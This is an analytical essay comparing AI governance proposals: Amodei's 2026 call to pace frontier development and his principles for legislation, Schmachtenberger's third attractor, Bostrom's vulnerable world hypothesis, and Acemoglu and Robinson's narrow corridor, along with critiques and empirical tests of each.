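In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on leading AI developers to improve their models more slowly. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously. The White House resisted it, and Beijing denounced it as a "Cold War playbook".

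In November, Amodei (2026) followed with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The plan can be judged against Schmachtenberger's two requirements, though Schmachtenberger does not make this comparison himself.

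The plan would help coordination within the United States, because a law would delay careful and careless companies alike. It also fits Schmachtenberger's view in 2024 that whoever might win an arms race is best placed to end it, since those who are behind dare not stop first. But American law doesn't bind laboratories in China, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once its developer has published it for anyone to download and run. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

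If the leaders made no progress for 90 days while Chinese developers kept going, that lead would disappear. A 60-day wait would leave about a month of it. These estimates overstate the loss, because the leaders could continue their research with older models, and followers who learn from the leaders' systems would slow down too. Still, each new generation of models would bring another wait. The plan could allow time to reach an agreement with China, but that agreement would still be needed.

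The requirement for checks raises a different problem. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends its regulator to its own benefit. This can easily happen. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but a fifth of revenue for one that earns $100 million. Evaluators may also hope for jobs at the companies they inspect. Goertzel, an AGI researcher, thinks the worry in Amodei's camp is sincere but "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest". Schmachtenberger is similarly suspicious of the whole industry. In 2024 he remarked that everyone who says AGI is inevitable also claims to be the right person to build it, and that nobody offers to help a better-qualified rival.

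However, Amodei's self-interest doesn't settle whether the plan is good. He is asking for outsiders to restrain his company along with its competitors. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. The answer to Sacks depends on details such as who appoints and pays the evaluators, whether they publish their findings and whether small developers are exempt. The government needs checks too, because an administration that can block training could use that power against a company that criticizes it. This would be harder if the government had to publish its reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals to the courts.

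The plan also doesn't impose Schmachtenberger's burden of proof unless the law forbids training until the developer has made a case for safety. If the law only lets the government block risky training, the government might have to show the danger. Amodei says he aims to make the risks very small, since "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero".

Congress may not pass any of it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Stanton expects the subject to get more attention when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but the White House may still resist.

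### Whether anything attracts society toward it

Schmachtenberger's proposal is much harder to test than Amodei's plan, which is open to criticism because it names particular powers and who would hold them. Schmachtenberger names criteria but no institution that would meet them, and he told Hagens that "the enactment thing is a real, real tricky thing". When Hagens asked how groups that served all of life could compete with armies and giant corporations, Schmachtenberger admitted that the prospects didn't look good. In 2024 he said that nobody has comprehensive suggestions for AI risk.

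Schmachtenberger's criteria are useful even without a blueprint, because they rule out a central AI and expose the gaps in Amodei's plan. But he also says that a group can safely build a superintelligence only if the group's own goal is the thriving of all life in perpetuity. No company or government has ever had that goal, so taken literally, this condition means that nobody should build a superintelligence. It leaves open what institutions could enforce that restraint.

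A good state of society that meets a set of criteria is an attractor only if something also pulls society toward it. Wilberg accepts this, writing that the third attractor must be a possible evolution of the current system, or it is merely a utopia. His slides, *Metacrisis and AI governance*, recommend harnessing existing trends, especially self-reinforcing feedback loops. However, they define the goal mainly by what it is not, under the headings "Not attractor 1" and "Not attractor 2". Many different societies could avoid both catastrophe and dystopia, and that description doesn't show that any of them would be stable.

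In the forum discussion of Wilberg's talk, *Metacrisis and AI governance*, Robert Bunge replied that the idea needs working prototypes before it can attract anyone. He also said that every spiritual tradition since Zoroaster has described the third attractor. If so, the ideal is old and widely shared, but people have failed to settle into it for some three thousand years. Wilberg answered that dynamical systems theory sets the concept apart from classical political philosophy. That is true only if someone identifies the forces that would pull society toward the good state and hold it there. Schmachtenberger's loop between wiser people and better institutions is a candidate, but it can also run in reverse, with bad institutions producing less wise people. Until someone shows what would make the loop run in the right direction, calling the good state an "attractor" only expresses a hope.

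Wilberg judges the wider theory favorably but in measured terms. He finds that AI governance researchers already knew three of its five main ideas: that there are many catastrophic threats, that competitive traps help cause them, and that AI is prominent among them. The two newer ideas are that civilization as a whole is misaligned and that it needs a third attractor. He argues that the field works mostly on preventing uncoordinated catastrophe and should give equal attention to preventing authoritarian control. One reader on the forum LessWrong, where he also posted *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, called the perspective "fresh and underexplored".

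Wilberg is right that a safety measure can create a dangerous concentration of power. But the two dangers don't necessarily deserve equal attention, because that depends on how likely each one is and how much researchers can do about it. Researchers also haven't completely neglected the risk of concentrated power, and Wilberg cites work by the research group Forethought on how AI could help someone stage a coup.

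The philosopher Steve McIntosh objects to the idea for a different reason. According to Daniela Bomatter's account of their interview, *Reflections after my Conversation with Steve McIntosh*, he believes culture develops through conflict between successive stages. Progressive postmodernism arose in opposition to modernity, and a later synthesis must preserve what is valuable in both. He therefore thinks Schmachtenberger is wrong to imply a fairly direct path to something better.

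The objection depends on the theory of stages, and history offers few clear cases of whole societies passing through them in a fixed order. Schmachtenberger also told Hagens that traditional and progressive impulses must balance each other, which is closer to McIntosh's position than the criticism suggests. But McIntosh has a point even without the stages, because people who disagree deeply about values would have to share any system of global coordination, and Schmachtenberger says little about how they would settle their disputes. McIntosh's synthesis has also been hard to enact. By his account, the "integral" culture meant to put it into practice seemed to be gaining ground in the early 2000s but then largely failed to catch on.

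## How it compares with Bostrom's vulnerable world and the narrow corridor

Two academic theories overlap with much of Schmachtenberger's account. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about how technology might destroy civilization and what people might accept to prevent it. The narrow corridor, a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, is about how a country can have a powerful state that its citizens still control. It includes an explanation of what would hold a society in the good state, which Schmachtenberger's account lacks.

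### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to caution.

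Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance. The discoverer could not keep the secret for long, because persuading colleagues to stay silent would mean telling them why. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments confiscate glass and batteries and execute people who hide them, but many cities are still destroyed.

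The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or a fall of over half in world output that lasts more than a decade. The default condition has three features:

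- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even when over 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

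He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. In Type-1, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to use devastating weapons, as the superpowers would have had if a first strike could have wiped out the other side's arsenal. In Type-2b, many people each gain by doing slight damage that adds up to disaster. This would happen if the same emissions warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. Type-0 is an accident that even well-coordinated people would have risked because they misjudged the danger. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954, made this kind of mistake. They expected six megatons and got 15 because they wrongly assumed that one form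 of lithium would not contribute.

Schmachtenberger's concept of multipolar traps covers Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities, but not Type-1. Someone who wants to end civilization is not responding to competition and would still be dangerous if every government cooperated. If Type-1 technologies are possible, a third attractor must also include a way to find and stop such people.

### Four remedies and their dangers

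Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, much better preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but governments and scientists could slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, they could discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers and improve the monitoring of disease outbreaks. This gives the world more time, but it isn't enough if defense remains harder than attack.

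Changing people's motives reduces the risk less than one might expect. Suppose that devastating civilization could take from one to 10,000 attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely. If 10,000 people are willing, devastation is certain, and halving their number lowers the chance only to about 92%. These numbers are invented, but Bostrom reasons the same way. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", his term for the people willing to cause such devastation, would reduce Type-1 risk by 5% or 10%.

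The remaining options are policing and governance. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings. Officers review anything suspicious and can send the police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, watching everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output.

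False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than money. Suppose one person in a million is a would-be destroyer, or about 8,000 people worldwide. If the software catches them all but also flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each would-be destroyer. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Staying within even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of at most one in 10,000.

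Domestic policing cannot stop governments from attacking each other, so Type-2a vulnerabilities call for a global institution that can order disarmament and inspect the results. Some Type-1 threats need both remedies, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could endanger everyone. Bostrom says one dominant superpower could, in principle, impose the necessary measures. He also worries that a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react, whereas a surveillance system takes years to build. Governments could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism".

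Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government only briefly because he considers them well known. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people timid and conventional. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the surveillance system. That safeguard works only while the parties remain independent, and whoever controlled the system would be well placed to pressure them. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

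### Replies from Nielsen and Ćirković

The physicist Michael Nielsen named the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the default condition continues. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he complains that many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it. He imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, which puts out ordinary fires. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but it is reasonable to conclude from his example that a long record of safety may only mean people don't yet know how to cause the disaster.

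Nielsen recoils from the panopticon but asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and preserve liberty. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done so little harm with all they know. However, those organizations operate in a country with courts, elections and a free press, and the companies have competitors. Nielsen lists the lack of competition among the correctable faults of past surveillance, but he also thinks surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which would make that fault hard to correct.

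In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and their prerequisites, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people could see dangerous branches in advance. In Bostrom's metaphor, this would mean looking into the urn before drawing from it. Ćirković answers doubts about whether such a map is feasible by citing experts who wrongly declared things impossible, but these cases show only that such experts can be wrong. A good map would also help attackers find dangerous technologies.

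Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create the enemies it is meant to catch. He names this after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo sarin attack, arose in a democracy. Still, repression does radicalize some people. If he is right that many would-be destroyers are people radicalized this way, a dystopia built to prevent catastrophe could make one more likely.

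### Whether control is a price or a failure

Bostrom considers that survival might require strong control, while Schmachtenberger counts such control as a second way to fail. Under the main version of Bostrom's hypothesis, a world tyranny that kept people alive and the economy running would count as having stabilized the world. Bostrom also mentions a version in which the disaster is extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's potential, and an endless tyranny might well count as such ruin.

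Suppose that without strong control the chance of devastation is 10%, and that control removes this risk but has a 20% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. Control is then worth having only if devastation is more than twice as bad as tyranny. Devastation would kill more than a billion people, but survivors could rebuild, whereas a tyranny without rivals might last for many generations. The choice therefore depends heavily on how long each outcome would last, which neither writer can say.

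Schmachtenberger and Bostrom are closer in practice than this suggests, because each wants both global coordination and safeguards. But if no institution can provide both, Schmachtenberger faces the same choice between them as Bostrom does.

### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson give some reason to think that strength and restraint can grow together. They call the state Leviathan, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes did. Where the Leviathan is absent, people live with violence or under rigid customs that leave little freedom. A despotic Leviathan keeps order but is accountable to nobody. A shackled Leviathan can enforce laws and provide services while an organized society keeps it under control. They describe states that are both repressive and ineffective as "Paper Leviathans", so the two failures can occur together.

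The corridor is the range in which state and society are balanced enough for both to grow stronger. As the state takes on new powers, citizens organize to control it, and organized citizens demand more of the state. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in place.

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023) turns the race into a mathematical model. An elite controls the state and invests in its capacity, s, for example by setting up tax offices. Citizens invest in their own capacity, x, which is their ability to organize and act together. Both capacities lie between 0 and 1 and decay without investment. Building capacity takes extra effort below a certain threshold, because the first tax office or association is the hardest to set up.

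The two sides then compete for the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if s is at least x plus a random amount that represents luck. Let h be the increase in a side's chance of winning per unit of added capacity. It is the same for both sides and greatest when they are equal, because a little extra strength can decide an even contest but hardly matters in a lopsided one. Each side invests up to the point where

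marginal cost of investment = h − extra cost below the threshold

The following numbers are not from the paper. Let h = (1 + cos π(s − x))/2, let capacity decay by 0.1 per unit of time, and let the threshold be 0.35, with an extra marginal cost equal to the shortfall. The ordinary marginal cost of investing an amount i is 0.2 + 3i. Replacing the decay takes an investment of 0.1, at a marginal cost of 0.5. Above the threshold, a side therefore grows when h is above 0.5, which is true when s and x are less than 0.5 apart. Three starting points lead to three outcomes:

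- From x = 0.5 and s = 0.6, h is about 0.98. Both sides grow until they reach 1, which is the inclusive state.
- From x = 0.2 and s = 0.8, h is about 0.35. Society shrinks to 0 and the state settles at 0.5, which is the despotic state.
- From x = 0.8 and s = 0.2, the reverse happens. The state shrinks to 0 and society settles at 0.5, which is the weak state.

The despotic state ends up with less capacity than the inclusive one because an elite without challengers has less reason to keep strengthening the state. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that this holds generally in their model.

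The inclusive state is an attractor in the strict sense, like the stable middle in the second of the two equations given earlier. If a shock cuts society's capacity from 1 to 0.7, society recovers. If the shock cuts it to 0.4, the country slides into despotism. Nobody has shown that Schmachtenberger's third attractor has this kind of stability. The model also shows how a society can be stable even though its members must keep struggling, because each side has the strongest reasons to make the effort near the balance.

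The three outcomes arise only if the players are impatient enough. If they care enough about the future, every country ends up inclusive, wherever it starts. Acemoglu and Robinson find impatience plausible because elites may die in wars or lose their states. The outcomes also depend on the ceiling of 1, which lets society catch up once the state can grow no further. Without it, an elite with even slightly cheaper investment would pull ahead until society could no longer keep up. This is a serious problem for any analogy with exponential technology, which keeps raising such ceilings.

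### Evidence for the corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the model with three European cases. The Swiss cantons had assemblies and swore oaths to help each other from 1291 on, and the Habsburg threat drew them into a stronger union. In Prussia, Frederick William, who came to power in 1640, won the right to collect taxes himself and later taxed without the consent of the representative Estates. Montenegro's clans resisted central rule, and a clansman assassinated a prince who had tried to tax the clans. War helped build an inclusive state in Switzerland and a despotic one in Prussia, but even constant fighting with the Ottomans did not produce a state in Montenegro. Competition between states can therefore push a country into the corridor or out of it.

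The evidence that inclusive states are stronger is thin. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that taxes around 1860 took about 10% of national income in Switzerland and 5% in Prussia. But Swiss federal taxes took only 1.8%, and they had no historical totals for the cantons. They inferred that cantonal taxes were large partly from the ratio of local to federal taxes a century later.

In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive* (2021), the economist Avinash Dixit praises the book's historical sweep but thinks it leaves many questions open. He argues that "state" and "society" need to be broken down into their parts and that the theory must deal with examples that contradict it. The first criticism also applies to the model, which treats each as a single player. Courts and armies can oppose each other within a state, and citizens can organize in support of a dictator. A large AI company doesn't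 fit neatly into either category.

Tests on country data have mostly gone against the theory. In *The Expansive Corridor*, Murphy and O'Reilly (2023) traced the strength of state and society in each country over time and found very little evidence that a balance between the two predicted improvement in both.

Hanioğlu and Yücel (2023), in *Analyzing Developmental Paths with Respect to the Narrow Corridor*, followed 48 countries from 1855 to 2015. They measured the strength of society with an index of civic participation, and the strength of the state with combined measures of the rule of law, control of territory, impartial administration and public goods. They defined the corridor as the range where the two scores were close to equal, and recorded each country's position every ten years. Countries at the low end of the corridor, where both scores were below average, moved to its better parts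 within a decade about 10% of the time. For countries outside the corridor, the figure was 16% if the state was too strong and 9% if society was. Hanioğlu and Yücel conclude that a developing country has better prospects outside the corridor than at its low end. On these totals, that is true only of countries with dominant states, and there were so few moves that the difference could be due to chance.

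Another of their results is more favorable to the theory. Countries in the better parts of the corridor were still there ten years later 98% of the time if the state was ahead and 89% if society was. An attractor would produce this pattern, but so would the general rise in both scores that they also found. The measures are questionable too. Japan counts as having too strong a state in every period, even as a postwar democracy. The state score also includes the rule of law, so it partly measures the restraint that the balance is meant to explain. These tests are a good reason to doubt that balance reliably makes countries develop, but they don't settle whether it protects liberty.

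### From one country to the world, and to AI

The corridor concerns liberty within one country, and countries inside it can still race each other. The United States was a democracy when it built the first atomic bomb, and Britain and France soon wanted their own. Extending the corridor to the world would require a global authority and a global public organized well enough to resist it, and neither exists today.

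Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier apply the corridor to AI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could lead toward a despotic Leviathan by giving the state new powers of surveillance and control, or toward an absent Leviathan by strengthening companies and other private groups so much that the state loses its legitimacy and its ability to govern. They examine these dangers in the decisions of individual officials, the structure of government agencies and the ways citizens influence government.

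AI could shift the balance in either direction by changing how official decisions are made and contested. A tax inspector can refuse an order to harass the government's critics, but software that replaces the inspector may carry it out. Citizens, meanwhile, could use AI to contest more decisions than courts and agencies can handle. Bullock, Hammond and Krier recommend technical safeguards, institutions that keep meaningful human oversight, and rules that adapt as the technology changes. These protections are sensible for a single country, but oversight takes time, and a government caught in the multipolar trap will be tempted to drop it for fear of a faster rival.

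The table compares the three ideas.

| | Third attractor | Vulnerable world | Narrow corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Global civilization | The world and its states | One country |
| Driving force | Rivalry and exponential technology | Dangerous inventions under weak policing and governance | Contest between state and society |
| Failures | Catastrophe and dystopia | Devastation, with tyranny as a risk of the remedy | Absent and despotic states |
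| Remedy | Global coordination with checks on power | Preventive policing and global governance | Balance between state and society |
| Evidence | Historical examples and thought experiments | Thought experiments and nuclear history | Formal model and case histories, with mostly unfavorable country tests |
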